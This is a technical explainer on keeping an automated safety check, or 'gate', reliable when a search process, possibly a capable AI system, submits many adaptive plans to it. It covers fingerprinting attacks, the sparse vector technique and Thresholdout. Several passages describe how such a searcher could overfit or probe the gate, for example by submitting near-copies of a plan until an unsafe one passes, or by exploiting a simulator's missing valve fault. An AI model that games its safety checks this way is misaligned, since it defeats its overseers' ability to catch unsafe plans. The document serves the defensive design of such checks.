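The searcher's method comes from fingerprinting codes, which Dan Boneh and James Shaw invented to trace illegal copies of films and software. A company hides a different pattern of marks in each customer's copy. Pirates who compare their copies can tamper with the marks that differ, but any mark their copies all share survives in the illegal version. With enough marks, the company can trace at least one pirate. In the interactive version, the company broadcasts a series, changes the marks in every episode, and cancels each pirate's subscription as soon as it identifies them.

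In the attack on a gate, possible scenarios take the place of customers, and the gate's own scenarios take the place of pirates:

1. The searcher lists possible scenarios, 2,000 times as many as the gate holds in Steinke and Ullman's proof.
2. For each query it picks a probability at random and tosses a coin with that bias for every scenario on the list. It then submits a plan that fails in exactly those scenarios whose coins came up heads.
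3. The gate sees the plan's results only in its own n scenarios, so its answer has to depend on them. If the plan fails in all of them, for example, the gate has to report a high failure rate.
4. The searcher rounds the answer to heads or tails and updates a tally for every scenario on the list. The tally rises if the scenario's coin agreed with the answer and falls if it didn't. Agreement counts for more when that side of the coin was unlikely.
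5. When a tally passes a threshold, the searcher concludes that the gate holds that scenario. It makes all later plans behave the same way there, so the scenario no longer helps the gate.
6. Once the searcher has found nearly all the scenarios, the gate has almost nothing left to base its answers on, and they go wrong.

The tally of a scenario that the gate doesn't hold drifts at random and typically reaches about √k after k queries. The combined tally of the gate's n scenarios rises by a roughly constant amount per query, so each averages about k/n. The searcher can tell the two groups apart once k/n exceeds √k, or equivalently once k exceeds n². Hardt and Ullman's code found only one scenario per n² queries, so they had to run it about n times. Giving some wrong answers doesn't protect the gate, because Steinke and Ullman's attack works even if nearly half the answers are wrong.

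The plan's description would otherwise reveal how the plan behaves in every scenario on the searcher's list, and a gate could use that to estimate the true failure rate. To prevent this, both proofs put a different secret key in each scenario's record and encrypt the plan's behaviour in that scenario with its key. The gate has the keys to only its own n scenarios, so it can't decrypt the rest. Such encryption exists if there are *one-way functions*, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nearly all modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. If each record is at least around n² bits long, Steinke and Ullman don't need the assumption, and their limit applies even to a gate with unlimited computing power.

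The plant's gate runs each plan in its scenarios and computes an answer only from the results, with or without noise. Theorists call such a gate *natural*, and the attack on it needs no encryption. *On Differential Privacy and Adaptive Data Analysis with Bounded Space* (2023) shows that a single efficient searcher can defeat every natural gate after about n² queries, even if all the possible scenarios are equally likely.

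For gates that do read plans, the searcher in the original proofs knows all the secret keys, which seems unfair. *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model* (2023) removes this advantage by splitting the searcher's role between two parties. One chooses the distribution, and the other chooses the queries without knowing the first party's secrets. The limit is still about n² queries.

These proofs establish how the limit grows but give much less information about its actual value. With Steinke and Ullman's constants, their attack takes roughly four million times n² queries, or about 10¹⁵ for 16,100 scenarios.

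The limit also depends on the tolerance τ. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, any efficient gate needs at least √k/τ + 1/τ² scenarios to answer k questions, while the usual noisy gate needs √k/τ². Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues closed this gap with a new kind of gate in *Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026), and checked their results in the proof assistant Lean.

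Their gate divides the scenarios into blocks and answers with a weighted average over the first block, plus noise. It isn't designed to stay close to the raw score q(S). Before each answer, it runs a noisy test comparing each block's average with the next block's. If two averages differ too much, it adjusts the weights to bring the averages closer. The last block's weights always stay equal. Later blocks need fewer corrections, so they reveal less about their scenarios and can keep the earlier blocks accurate.

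For the plant, the new formula gives 7,500 scenarios, while the old one gives 250,000. But the theorem multiplies the 7,500 by an unspecified power of a logarithm that is about 17 here. Squaring the logarithm would bring the total to about 2 million scenarios, and cubing it to about 36 million. The owners therefore can't yet tell whether the new gate would need fewer than the 24 million scenarios that Gaussian noise needs.

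### Whether the gate needs noise

Without noise the limit is much lower, at about n log n queries for the searcher with unlimited computing power that Cohen and colleagues considered. A small example shows how that searcher chooses its questions. Suppose that there are eight possible operating conditions, numbered 1 to 8, and that the gate holds three of them and rounds every failure rate to 0 or 1. The searcher knows the rounding rule and has narrowed the gate's scenarios down to four possible sets. For each set, it works out how the gate would score a plan that fails in conditions 1 to j and is safe in the rest:

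| Possible set | j = 2 | j = 3 | j = 4 | j = 5 | j = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {2, 3, 8} | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {1, 4, 7} | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| {2, 5, 6} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| {3, 6, 7} | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The searcher submits the plan with j = 4, because either answer rules out two of the four sets. It then makes a new table for the remaining sets.

There is always a useful column. Whichever scenarios it holds, an accurate gate must give a score near 0 to a plan that never fails and near 1 to a plan that always fails. Each move one column to the right changes the plan's behaviour in a single condition, and a natural gate's answer can change only if the gate holds that condition. Few of the possible sets contain it, so few rows change at once. (If a condition appears in most of the remaining sets, the searcher makes every plan fail there.) The rows therefore can't all switch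 from low to high together, so in some column no single answer fills more than 90 percent of the rows. Submitting that column's plan rules out at least a tenth of the sets.

In the proof, the gate's n scenarios are drawn from 20n possible ones, so there are at most (20n)ⁿ possible sets. With 16,100 scenarios, about 1.9 million queries are enough to force an error of more than ten percentage points, far fewer than n², which is 259 million. The first version of the paper, in July 2026, extended this result to gates that read plans, but only under special conditions. The revised version covers these gates in general, with a proof that Cohen and colleagues obtained using ChatGPT.

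If the gate adds noise from a secret seed, the searcher can use one table row for each combination of scenarios and seed. A seed of b bits multiplies the number of rows by 2ᵇ, but each query still removes a tenth of them. A 256-bit seed therefore adds only about 1,700 queries to the limit.

If a deterministic simulator only rounds its scores, finer or coarser rounding changes the entries in the table but not the argument. But no real searcher could draw up the table, because for 16,100 scenarios the number of rows has more than 88,000 digits. The practical danger is still the recipe with 9,999 settings, which takes hardly any computing and isn't stopped by rounding. The engineers should therefore add noise instead of looking for a better rounding rule. A standard cryptographic generator with a secret 256-bit seed works as well as true noise against a searcher that can't break modern cryptography,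 so they don't need a physical source of randomness for every answer.

Cohen and colleagues draw the seed from the scenarios themselves. They divide half of the scenarios into blocks and compare two sequences within each block. The block yields a 1 if the first sequence comes earlier in dictionary order and a 0 if it comes later. These bits are fair because the two sequences were equally likely to appear in the opposite order. A generator stretches the bits into noise for answers that use only the other half of the scenarios. With 16,100 scenarios, this method gives 89 bits, fewer than the 128 engineers usually want for a cryptographic key, so a gate that can store a random key should use one instead.

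### Easier and harder cases

The n² limit assumes an enormous number of possible scenarios. If 20 yes-or-no facts describe a scenario completely, there are only about a million, and a gate can keep an estimated probability for each one and predict a plan's failure rate from those estimates. It uses the recorded scenarios only to check its predictions, and corrects the estimates when a prediction is wrong. After a limited number of corrections, the predictions are good for almost any plan, and the number of safe queries can grow exponentially with n. However, the computation doubles with every extra fact and becomes impossible well before 300 facts. Gribelyuk and colleagues combined this method with their own. For a million possible scenarios and a two-point tolerance, a rough estimate from their formula, ignoring constants and logarithms, is that the combination starts to help at around 35,000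 queries.

A gate can handle a huge number of possible scenarios if the engineers already know roughly how common each one is. Huh (2026), in *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions*, assumes a known generator of scenarios and a number λ such that no scenario is more than 1/λ times as likely under P as under the generator. Huh's gate uses the generator to predict failure rates, lists the plans for which it was badly wrong, and uses that list to improve later predictions. The list can't grow beyond a fixed length, however many queries the searcher makes. Few different short lists are possible, so the union bound works again, and the number of scenarios the gate needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries.

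With λ = 1/10, Huh's formula gives about 49 million scenarios for 10,000 plans and 67 million for a million plans, ignoring an unspecified constant. Gaussian noise needs 24 million for 10,000 plans and 265 million for a million. Huh's method fails if the plant encounters conditions that the generator never produces, because then no λ is small enough. Steinke and Ullman's secret keys create this problem, since no generator could reproduce them.

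Making the searcher submit its plans in batches also helps. With k queries in r batches, the right gate can keep the error to about r·√(log k/n). The owners then need to know how many batches a search requires. AdaptFun, a program by Liu and colleagues, estimates this from the search's source code. It maps which queries depend on which earlier answers, works out how often each step can repeat, and looks for the longest chain of dependent queries. The estimate may be too high but is never too low. If an AI agent reads all the earlier answers before each query, however, the chain includes every query in the search.

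A few rounds can still be enough for an attack. *Finite-Size Limits of Adaptive Pauli Prediction* (2026) reports that Xin Lyu and Kunal Talwar have proved a lower bound that needs only about log U rounds when U, the number of possible scenarios, is small enough for the prediction method to work.

Some searchers adapt at every step but gradually forget earlier answers. Zrnic and Hardt (2019), in *Natural Analysts in Adaptive Data Analysis*, call a searcher *progressive* if each step shrinks the influence of its earlier memory by a fixed factor. Suppose the factor is 0.9, the searcher stores its memory to six decimal places, and no answer changes that memory by more than the answer's own size. Then only about the last 154 answers can affect its next plan. By their theorem, about 2.9 million scenarios would keep 10,000 scores within the plant's tolerance without adding any noise to them.

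A *conservative* searcher reacts less and less to new answers. Gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is conservative if its steps shrink over time. This may help explain why it overfits less than the worst-case theory predicts.

Both guarantees depend on limited precision. A searcher whose memory has unlimited digits can store every old answer in the far decimal places, and Zrnic and Hardt prove that it can overfit as badly as any other searcher. Showing the searcher only its last few queries and answers is not enough either, because it can hide older answers in the details of new queries.

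Related scenarios lower the limit, to about n queries in the worst case that Rapoport and colleagues constructed. For example, if 10,000 records contain only 100 different ones, each appearing 100 times, squaring the number of different records gives 10,000 queries, the same as the total number of records. If the plant's 16,100 scenarios are variations on 50 recorded storms, the owners should base their query limit on a number much closer to 50.

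If queries are unrestricted, related records can make even a single query impossible to answer. Rapoport and colleagues give the example of a dataset in which every record has the value 1/2. The dataset could have come from a distribution with a true average of 1/4 or from one with a true average of 3/4.

### Whether an AI searcher is the worst case

The attacks require little of a searcher. The fingerprinting method keeps one number for each possible scenario and does simple arithmetic after each answer. A capable AI system could therefore program it from the published papers. Such a system can store every answer exactly, and nobody can inspect it to confirm that it is progressive or conservative. Its developers may also replace it with a stronger version while the gate stays the same.

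But the attack also requires plans that fail in an arbitrary pattern of scenarios. A plan written as a computer program could do this, for example by shutting off the cooling whenever the digits of the sensor readings add up to an odd number. The owners can make the attack harder by restricting plans to a form that can't produce arbitrary patterns of failure, such as a dozen valve settings. They would also have a good chance of noticing the attack, since the searcher would submit huge numbers of strange plans, many of which fail about half the time.

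The number of queries needed is another obstacle. If the gate has 24 million scenarios and adds noise of 0.15 points, the recipe that picks each setting's direction from its failure rate would need about ten billion queries to produce an error of two points, while the guarantee covers only 10,000. Better attacks exist, but the proofs don't establish how many fewer queries they would need. A capable searcher may instead exploit systematic errors, which is much easier. For example, two queries were enough to confirm that the simulator left out sticking valves.

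A search of 10,000 plans is therefore unlikely to come near the n² limit. The owners need 24 million scenarios because they want a proof that covers every searcher, and the best proof with explicit constants requires far more data than any known attack shows to be necessary. If they can't get that many, a trial search on two sets of scenarios is better evidence about their searcher than any worst-case bound.

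## Noisy pass-fail checks with the sparse vector technique

The Gaussian mechanism uses the same amount of privacy budget for every answer, even though most answers in a long search show only that another plan isn't good enough. With the *sparse vector technique*, a gate can reject any number of plans using a single fixed amount of budget, and it uses more only when a plan passes.

Its building block is an algorithm called AboveThreshold, which Cynthia Dwork and four colleagues introduced in 2009. The original looks for the first large value in a stream of queries. A safety gate looks for the first low failure rate, so the comparison here is reversed:

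1. The owners choose a passing score T and a privacy loss ε. The gate draws one number from a Laplace distribution with scale 2/(εn), adds it to T, and keeps this noisy threshold secret.
2. When a plan q arrives, the gate computes its failure rate q(S) and adds fresh Laplace noise with scale 4/(εn).
3. If the noisy score is above the noisy threshold, the gate answers "fail" and waits for the next plan, keeping the same noisy threshold.
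4. Otherwise it answers "pass" and halts.

To allow c passes, the textbook version restarts the algorithm after each pass with a new noisy threshold. Each run gets a budget of ε/c, so all the noise grows by a factor of c. *Understanding the Sparse Vector Technique for Differential Privacy* (Lyu, Su and Li, 2016) shows that the gate can keep one noisy threshold throughout, and that the threshold's noise doesn't need to grow with c. Their version splits ε into ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the plans, and adds noise of scale 1/(ε₁n) to the threshold and 2c/(ε₂n) to each score. After the last pass, the gate can either close or answer "fail" to everything without looking at the scenarios. The algorithm in *On Differentially Private Counting on Trees* (2022) similarly gives its default answer once the budget has run out.

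### Why rejections cost nothing extra

Ordinary composition would charge kε for k comparisons at ε each. AboveThreshold costs ε however many queries it handles, which *Proving Differential Privacy via Probabilistic Couplings* (2016) calls a remarkable feature. The proof by Lyu and colleagues compares the probability of one transcript under two adjacent scenario sets, S and S′:

1. The transcript fixes which plans the searcher submitted. Replacing one scenario changes each plan's score by at most 1/n.
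2. Take the plans that failed on S. With the same noise they would also fail on S′ if the noisy threshold were 1/n lower. One small shift of the threshold covers every failure, whether there are ten or ten million.
3. The threshold noise has scale 1/(ε₁n), so a shift of 1/n changes its probability density by a factor of at most e^ε₁. All the failures together therefore cost ε₁.
4. A plan that passed on S now faces a threshold 1/n lower, and its score on S′ may be 1/n higher. It still passes if its own noise is 2/n lower. With noise of scale 2c/(ε₂n) this costs ε₂/c, so c passes cost ε₂.

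A failed check uses none of the privacy budget, but it gives the searcher another draw of the noise, so a gate likely to receive more proposals needs a wider safety margin.

### Counting passes or counting failures

The threshold can also shift the other way, so that only failures count toward the limit. It can't shift both ways at once, so the gate has to count one of the two answers, and it should count the rarer one. Early in a search most plans fail, so the gate should count passes. If the searcher is making small changes to a plan that already works, perhaps 9,700 of its 10,000 proposals will pass, and a limit of 300 failures requires much less noise than a limit of 9,700 passes.

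If only failures use up the budget, a gate can still answer "pass" after the budget runs out. A gate that did this by default would approve every later query, so it must stop approving anything once the budget is gone.

### Scenarios for 10,000 proposals and 20 passes

Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the standard accuracy theorem, which *Deciding Accuracy of Differential Privacy Schemes* (2020) restates. For the plant it means that, with probability at least 1 − β, every plan that passes has a score of at most T + α, and every plan that fails before the budget runs out has a score of at least T − α, where

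α = 8c·(ln k + ln(2c/β)) / (εn)

The owners want no passing plan to exceed the 3 percent limit. They can split their two-point tolerance evenly between the noise and sampling error, which puts the passing score T at 1 percent. They can split β the same way, with 0.025 for each. For 10,000 proposals and 20 passes, α is then 2,654/(εn), which must not exceed 0.01.

For sampling error they can use the max-information formula for private answers. With γ = 0.0125, it requires

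20·exp(−2·0.01²·n + ε²n/2 + ε·√(n·ln(2/γ)/2)) + γ ≤ 0.025

The smallest n that meets both conditions is about 13.6 million scenarios, with ε near 0.0195. The version by Lyu and colleagues needs about 3.2 million, with ε = 0.0189.

Exact verdicts with the same limit of 20 passes need about 185,000 scenarios, so at this scale noise greatly increases the number needed. But noisy verdicts and noisy scores can share one privacy budget in any order, whereas the order can matter when the verdicts are exact. The noisy test is also a component of larger algorithms, such as gates that predict failure rates and use privacy budget only when a prediction is badly wrong.

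### Unsafe plans that pass by luck

As with noisy scores, T has to lie far enough below the highest score the owners would accept to allow for the luckiest draw of noise. The size of this offset follows from the shape of the noise:

1. Laplace noise with scale b exceeds t in a given direction with probability ½·exp(−t/b).
2. Let b₁ be the scale of the threshold noise. It raises the threshold by more than b₁·ln(1/(2β₁)) with probability β₁.
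3. Let b₂ be the scale of the noise on each plan. By the union bound, the chance that any of k draws lowers a score by more than b₂·ln(k/(2β₂)) is at most β₂.
4. A plan can therefore pass with a score above T + b₁·ln(1/(2β₁)) + b₂·ln(k/(2β₂)) with probability at most β₁ + β₂.

With 3.2 million scenarios, b₁ is about 0.021 points and b₂ about 0.072. For β₁ = 0.0025 and β₂ = 0.0225, the offset is 0.11 + 0.88, or about one point. Cutting the chance of a false pass from 2.5 percent to 0.1 percent adds only about 0.3 points to the offset.

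Suppose the owners left out the offset and set T at 2 percent, allowing only for sampling error. A plan that scored 2.2 percent would have about a 3 percent chance of passing. Because rejections use none of the privacy budget, a searcher could submit slight variants of the plan and expect a pass after roughly 30 tries. The ln k term in the offset guards against this.

Because of the offset, the gate rejects some good plans. With T at 1 percent, it rejects a plan that scores 0.8 percent about 3 percent of the time, and one that scores exactly 1 percent half the time. A plan that scores 2 percent may well meet the owners' limit of 3 percent, but it has about one chance in two million of passing. An exact gate with the same 3.2 million scenarios could set its passing score at about 2.5 percent.

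The trade-off becomes unworkable when the tolerated failure rate is far below the noise. If the plant's limit were one failure in 10,000, an offset of one percentage point would be 100 times the limit, and T would have to be about −0.99 percent. Even a plan that never failed would have less than one chance in a million of passing. An exact gate works much better here. If it passes only plans with no failures, about 1.5 million scenarios are enough to enforce that limit over 10,000 proposals and 20 passes.

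### Versions that broke the guarantee

Small changes to the algorithm can destroy its privacy, and several got into print with proofs attached. Lyu and colleagues compared six versions and found that only two, the textbook's and their own, delivered the ε they promised. The other four went wrong in different ways:

- Roth (2011), in *The Sparse Vector Technique*, a set of lecture notes, returned the noisy score itself when a query crossed the threshold. In the plant, the noisy threshold must be at least as high as any noisy score that passed, so each reported score gives away something about the threshold, and later failures are no longer free. A gate that wants to report the score of a passing plan must draw new noise for it and charge for it separately.
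- Lee and Clifton (2014) didn't increase the noise on each query with the number of positive answers allowed. The real privacy loss is (1 + 6c)/4 times the stated ε, or about 30 times for 20 passes.
- R. Chen and colleagues (2015) put no limit on the number of positive answers, and no finite ε describes the result.
- Stoddard and colleagues (2014) also had no limit, and added noise to the threshold but none to the individual queries.

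The last two mistakes probably come from a half-correct proof. Shifting the threshold one way covers any number of failures and shifting it the other way covers any number of passes, but a transcript that contains both needs both shifts at once. Chen and Machanavajjhala (2015), in *On the Privacy Properties of Variants on the Sparse Vector Technique*, had already concluded that versions without a limit are not private. They were right, but Lyu and colleagues found that their proof also contained an error, because the same reasoning would imply that a correct version is not private.

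Two early algorithms made a subtler mistake. To test how far a prediction was from the true answer, they added noise to the difference before taking its absolute value, when they should have added it afterwards. Because an absolute value is never negative, a single positive answer revealed a limit on the threshold noise.

The counterexamples in these proofs also make good tests. The engineers can set ε = 1 and give the gate two invented plans. On one scenario set, plan A fails exactly as often as T allows and plan B fails one time fewer. On an adjacent set, the two counts are swapped. They then run the gate thousands of times on each set and count how often it fails A and passes B. In a correct gate, neither frequency can be more than e (about 2.7) times the other. The version without noise on individual scores fails A and passes B in about 20 percent of runs on the first set and never on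 the second.

To catch a missing limit on passes, the engineers need a longer test. On one set, every plan is exactly at the threshold, while on the other, half of the plans are one failure above it and the rest are one failure below. The gap in probability then grows exponentially with the number of plans, but each transcript also becomes rarer, so sampling works only for short sequences and a fairly large ε.

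A computer-checked proof can cover cases that sampling misses. *Proving Differential Privacy with Shadow Execution* (2019) describes a tool that verified the algorithm after a programmer supplied two short annotations and one loop invariant, a condition that holds on every pass through the loop. *Verified Foundations for Differential Privacy* (2024) contains a machine-checked proof, but only for queries fixed in advance, so it doesn't cover an adaptive searcher.

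A correct proof can also guarantee too little privacy to be useful. *Differentially private testing for relevant dependencies in high dimensions* (2025) examined a version of the technique that Zhu and Wang published in 2020, and for one choice of noise the guarantee was ε ≤ 450, which amounts to no privacy. Judging a gate therefore requires the value of ε as well as the proof.

### Refinements

Part of the reduction from 13.6 million to 3.2 million scenarios comes from dividing the budget better. Lyu and colleagues minimise the combined variance of the two kinds of noise by setting ε₁ : ε₂ = 1 : (2c)^(2/3), or about 1 to 12 for 20 passes. In one experiment, they looked for the 50 most frequent items in a dataset at ε = 0.1. The items that the textbook version picked were on average about 30 percent as frequent as the true top 50, while those picked by their own versions fell short by less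 than 5 percent.

When the number of passes, c, is large, the sharper composition theorem makes the noise grow with √c instead of c. *Differentially Private All-Pairs Min Cut Values* (2026) states such a version with explicit constants. At δ = 10⁻⁵, its margin is smaller than the textbook version's only above about 92 passes. The number of scenarios needed for exact verdicts grows roughly in proportion to c, so the noisy gate must eventually need fewer. In a rough calculation where one plan in a thousand passes, that happens only at several hundred thousand passes.

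The margin can also depend on how soon a good plan appears. *Function Privatization in the Local Model* (2026) gives a bound for a gate that halts at the first pass. The bound uses the position of the first plan that is clearly good enough instead of the total number of queries. Even if that plan is the 10,000th, the margin is about half the textbook margin. The owners can't know the position in advance, so they still have to set T for the longest search they allow.

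*Private Learning of Littlestone Classes, Revisited* (2025) uses a version of the technique that tests each query independently. This makes its accuracy easier to analyse, but it gives only (ε, δ)-privacy, with an extra loss of the order of ε·log(1/δ).

*The Sparse Vector Technique, Revisited* (Kaplan, Mansour and Stemmer, 2020) presents ThresholdMonitor, a gate that doesn't restart after a positive answer. It counts how often each record contributes to positive answers and deletes the record when its count reaches a set limit. The error then grows with the square root of that limit instead of the square root of c, so it is much smaller if each record contributes to only a few positive answers.

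This wouldn't help a gate that counts passes, because a passing plan succeeds in nearly every scenario, so nearly every scenario contributes to every pass. It looks more promising for a gate that counts failures. If rejected plans fail in 5 percent of scenarios, an average scenario contributes to only one rejection in 20. But the hardest scenarios, such as a storm in which most bad plans fail, would reach the limit first. Once the gate had deleted them, a plan that failed only in such storms could pass. The accuracy theorem of Kaplan and colleagues doesn't prevent this, because it guarantees accuracy only on the records that remain. The owners would have to set the limit higher than even the hardest scenario is likely to reach, which would lose much of the saving.

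### What a pass gives away

From each pass, the searcher learns that a plan's score is near or below T, and it can use that plan to start exploring the boundary. It can alter the plan slightly and see whether the new one also passes. If the two plans differ only in how they handle one storm, comparing their verdicts can reveal whether the gate holds that storm, much as the two salary averages revealed the newcomer's pay. Noise hides the difference in a single comparison, but not when the searcher can make an unlimited number of them.

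The gate must count a near-copy of a plan that has already passed as another pass, because the proof allows for c passes in total, however similar the plans are. If the gate with 3.2 million scenarios let 5,000 near-copies pass without counting them, the privacy loss from passes would rise from 0.017 to about 4.4, and a transcript could be nearly 80 times as likely under one scenario set as under an adjacent one. Only an exact repeat can go uncounted, provided that the gate returns the stored verdict.

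The gate also can't simply screen for suspicious pairs of plans. Dwork and Roth warn that refusing a query can itself reveal information, and that it may be impossible to compute whether two queries form an attack. The owners can safely refuse near-copies with a rule based only on the plans' settings, such as refusing any plan whose settings are all within 1 percent of those of a plan that has passed. This saves passes but prevents fine adjustments.

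None of this hides from the searcher that the simulator leaves out the valve failure. The hot-running plan scores 1 percent in the simulator, exactly the passing score, so the gate passes it about half the time. Rejections don't use up any of the privacy budget, and the searcher will probably need to try only a few slight variants to get one approved.

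## Checking the searcher's own estimates with a reusable holdout

A gate that counts passes reduces the searcher's budget each time a plan passes. *Thresholdout*, which Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2015, reduces it only when the searcher's own estimate of a plan's failure rate is badly off. The searcher submits this estimate with each plan. If it roughly agrees with the result on the gate's scenarios, the gate returns the same estimate, and the searcher learns only that it was about right. Otherwise, the gate returns its own score.

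In the original version, an analyst explores a training set freely, and only the algorithm can read a second dataset, the *holdout*. The estimate is the average on the training set. In the plant, the gate's scenarios S are the holdout:

1. The owners choose a threshold T, a noise scale σ and a budget of B corrections. The gate adds Laplace noise of scale 2σ to T and keeps the result secret.
2. The searcher submits a plan q with an estimate e. If the budget is gone, the gate refuses to answer.
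3. Otherwise the gate computes q(S) and checks whether the gap between q(S) and e exceeds the noisy threshold plus fresh Laplace noise of scale 4σ.
4. If the gap is smaller, the gate returns e, and the budget stays the same.
5. If the gap is larger, the gate returns q(S) plus Laplace noise of scale σ, reduces the budget by one and draws new noise for the threshold.

This is the sparse vector technique applied to the size of the disagreement. The transcript is differentially private with ε = 2B/(σn) and δ = 0, however many estimates the gate confirms. In the paper's pseudocode and proof, the corrected answer is a noisy holdout average. One sentence in the introduction calls it a noisy *training* average, but a gate built that way would never correct an estimate.

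### A cheap model corrected by a trusted one

Dwork and colleagues remark that their guarantee holds for estimates from any source, not just a training set, which suggests a way to arrange a query gate. The searcher gets its own world model that takes little compute to run, perhaps a neural network that approximates the plant, and runs it as often as it likes. It submits only promising plans to the gate, and it sees the trusted model's score only when its own model is wrong.

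The searcher's own model has to be accurate. With a tolerance of two points, any estimate that is off by more than one point counts as a potential correction under the guarantee. With B = 20, the model can be off by that much on at most 19 of the 10,000 plans. If it leaves out pump failures, it will be wrong about every plan that relies on a pump, so the searcher must fix it after the first few corrections or use up the whole budget on one mistake.

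Dwork and colleagues also describe a one-sided version, which suits a safety gate. It corrects an estimate only if the holdout gives a worse result, so the searcher's estimates use none of the budget for corrections when they are too pessimistic. Neither version reduces the trusted model's computation on the plans that reach it, because the gate still runs each of them in all n scenarios.

Now suppose both models assume the relief valve always closes. Both estimate a 1 percent failure rate for the hot-running plan, so the gate confirms the estimate and the owners learn nothing about the valve. The confirmation also uses none of the budget, so B doesn't limit how many such plans the searcher can submit.

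The two models are especially likely to share flaws if the engineers train the cheap model to imitate the trusted one. This is the easiest way to avoid corrections, but the cheap model also learns the trusted model's mistakes.

If the low-compute model includes sticking valves and the trusted model doesn't, the low-compute model gives the right estimate of 7 percent, and the standard gate replaces it with a wrong one of about 1 percent. The one-sided version would keep the 7 percent. But a searcher looking for exploits could submit 1 percent as its estimate and learn from the confirmation that the trusted model misses the fault.

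### A billion scenarios

The main theorem sets T = 3τ/4 and σ = τ/(96·ln(4k/β)). With probability at least 1 − β, every answer is then within τ of q(P), for as long as fewer than B estimates have missed by more than τ/2. When B is small, the theorem requires

n ≥ 1536·B·ln(4k/β)/τ²

For the plant, with B = 20, this is 1536 × 20 × 13.59/0.0004, or about 1.04 billion scenarios. Running 10,000 plans in all of them would take about ten trillion simulations. Giving every plan its own fresh scenarios would take only 161 million. Thresholdout does better in long searches because the number of scenarios it needs grows only with the logarithm of k. For a million plans, it needs 1.4 billion scenarios, while fresh sets need 22 billion.

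The theorem also gives a bound that grows with √B instead of B. This is the basis for Hardt's summary that the number of times a holdout can be used grows roughly as the square of its size. But the constants are so large that this bound requires 40 billion scenarios in the example. It is smaller than the linear bound only above about 30,000 corrections, which is three times the number of plans.

Counting transcripts gives the same guarantee with far fewer scenarios. If the gate uses an exact threshold of 1.5 points and rounds each correction to the nearest three points, half a point is left for sampling error, and about 4.5 million scenarios are enough.

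Most of the difference comes from how the proof divides the tolerance. The noise in all 10,000 checks must together stay within an eighth of τ, which limits σ to about 0.0015 percentage points. The gate needs a very large number of scenarios to hide a single one behind so little noise. The proof also reserves only an eighth of τ for sampling error, and it keeps the noise in a corrected answer 42 times smaller than the tolerance allows. *The Everlasting Database* (Woodworth, Feldman and colleagues, 2018) showed that noise twice as large is safe, which halves the requirement to about 520 million scenarios.

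### The original experiments

Dwork and colleagues say the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and they ran their experiments with looser settings. They set T to 0.04 and a noise parameter to 0.01, and used Gaussian instead of Laplace noise.

The first experiment had nothing to discover. The training set and the holdout each had 10,000 data points with 10,000 variables, all drawn from a standard normal distribution, and every point had a random label of +1 or −1. No classifier could truly do better than 50 percent. The analyst followed a common recipe:

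1. Measure how strongly each variable correlates with the label on the training set and on the holdout.
2. Keep the variables whose two correlations have the same sign and are both at least 0.01 in size, which is one standard deviation of pure chance.
3. Take the 500 of these with the largest training correlations, and let each cast an equally weighted vote in the direction of its correlation.

With an ordinary holdout, the resulting classifier scored over 63 percent on both the training and holdout sets, so the holdout did not reveal the overfitting. Dwork and colleagues point out that cross-validation would not have helped, because it would still use the same data to choose the variables and test the classifier.

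When the analyst reached the holdout only through Thresholdout, the classifier showed essentially no overfitting to it. Thresholdout's reported accuracy could be off by up to four points, because it returns the training score whenever that score is within four points of the holdout score. The protection comes mainly from the second step of the recipe. For most variables, the training and holdout correlations differ by less than the threshold, so the analyst gets back the training figure and learns almost nothing about the holdout. The final classifier then scores well on the training set but not on the holdout, so Thresholdout corrects its score.

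A gate could avoid overfitting by never revealing anything useful, so the second experiment included a real signal. The researchers shifted the averages of 20 variables by 0.06 in the direction of the label. A classifier that used those variables perfectly would be about 61 percent accurate. The analyst still found a good classifier through Thresholdout, without overfitting the holdout.

Both experiments used artificial data and one analyst, who wasn't trying to defeat the algorithm. The theorem doesn't cover these experiments, because even with a budget of one correction, it would require over seven million data points for 95 percent confidence across 10,000 queries at this threshold.

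### Later tests and criticism

De Stefani and Upfal (2019), in *A Rademacher Complexity Based Method for Controlling Power and Confidence Level*, call the published graphs an idealised illustration rather than statistically valid results. They also found that the results depend heavily on a preprocessing step that appears in the code but not in the paper. They calculate that the theorem requires 3.7 million data points for ten queries and one correction, with a tolerance of five percentage points and 90 percent confidence. Using fresh data for each query would take about 10,600 data points in total.

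De Stefani and Upfal's own method, RadaBound, handled similar settings with 4,000 points. It returns exact averages, estimates how well the queries so far could fit random noise, and stops when that estimate gets too high. But its guarantee fails against a simple adaptive searcher. Suppose there are 10,000 data points with random labels and 10,000 meaningless yes-no features. A searcher that tests each feature and then combines them all, as in the recipe with 9,999 settings, gets a classifier that scores about 79 percent when its true accuracy is 50 percent. RadaBound's formulas would still give an error bound of at most about six points, because one extra query hardly changes its estimate. De Stefani and Upfal are right about how much data Thresholdout's theorem requires, but RadaBound isn't a safe replacement.

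Thresholdout has done much better in tests than in theory. *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* describes runs of up to 40,000 queries with an error tolerance of ten percentage points. With more than 5,000 data points, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 accurately, though its proven bounds guaranteed nothing at those sizes. The Gaussian mechanism couldn't do this even with the largest dataset tested. However, the test suited Thresholdout because only about 200 of the 40,000 queries were built from earlier answers to overfit.

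The researchers also looked for the most damaging query they could construct against each mechanism, using 5,000 data points. Against the Gaussian mechanism, the damage came within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit. Against Thresholdout, it fell far short of the limit, and attacks adapted from fingerprinting did no better. Either the limit proven for Thresholdout is very loose or nobody has yet found a sufficiently strong attack.

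The same paper proposes a successor called *Guess and Check*. Any method may supply an estimate and a margin of error, and the gate confirms both if the estimate is close enough to the holdout score. If not, the gate returns a rounded holdout score. The gate adds no noise and gets its guarantee by counting possible transcripts, so the size of the holdout it needs depends on how many estimates fail. With the plant's numbers, and half a point reserved for sampling error, the holdout would need about 460,000 scenarios if no estimate failed and about 5 million if 20 did. In one run with 30,000 data points, only four of 40,000 estimates failed, and the guaranteed margin was almost always within a factor of two of the real error.

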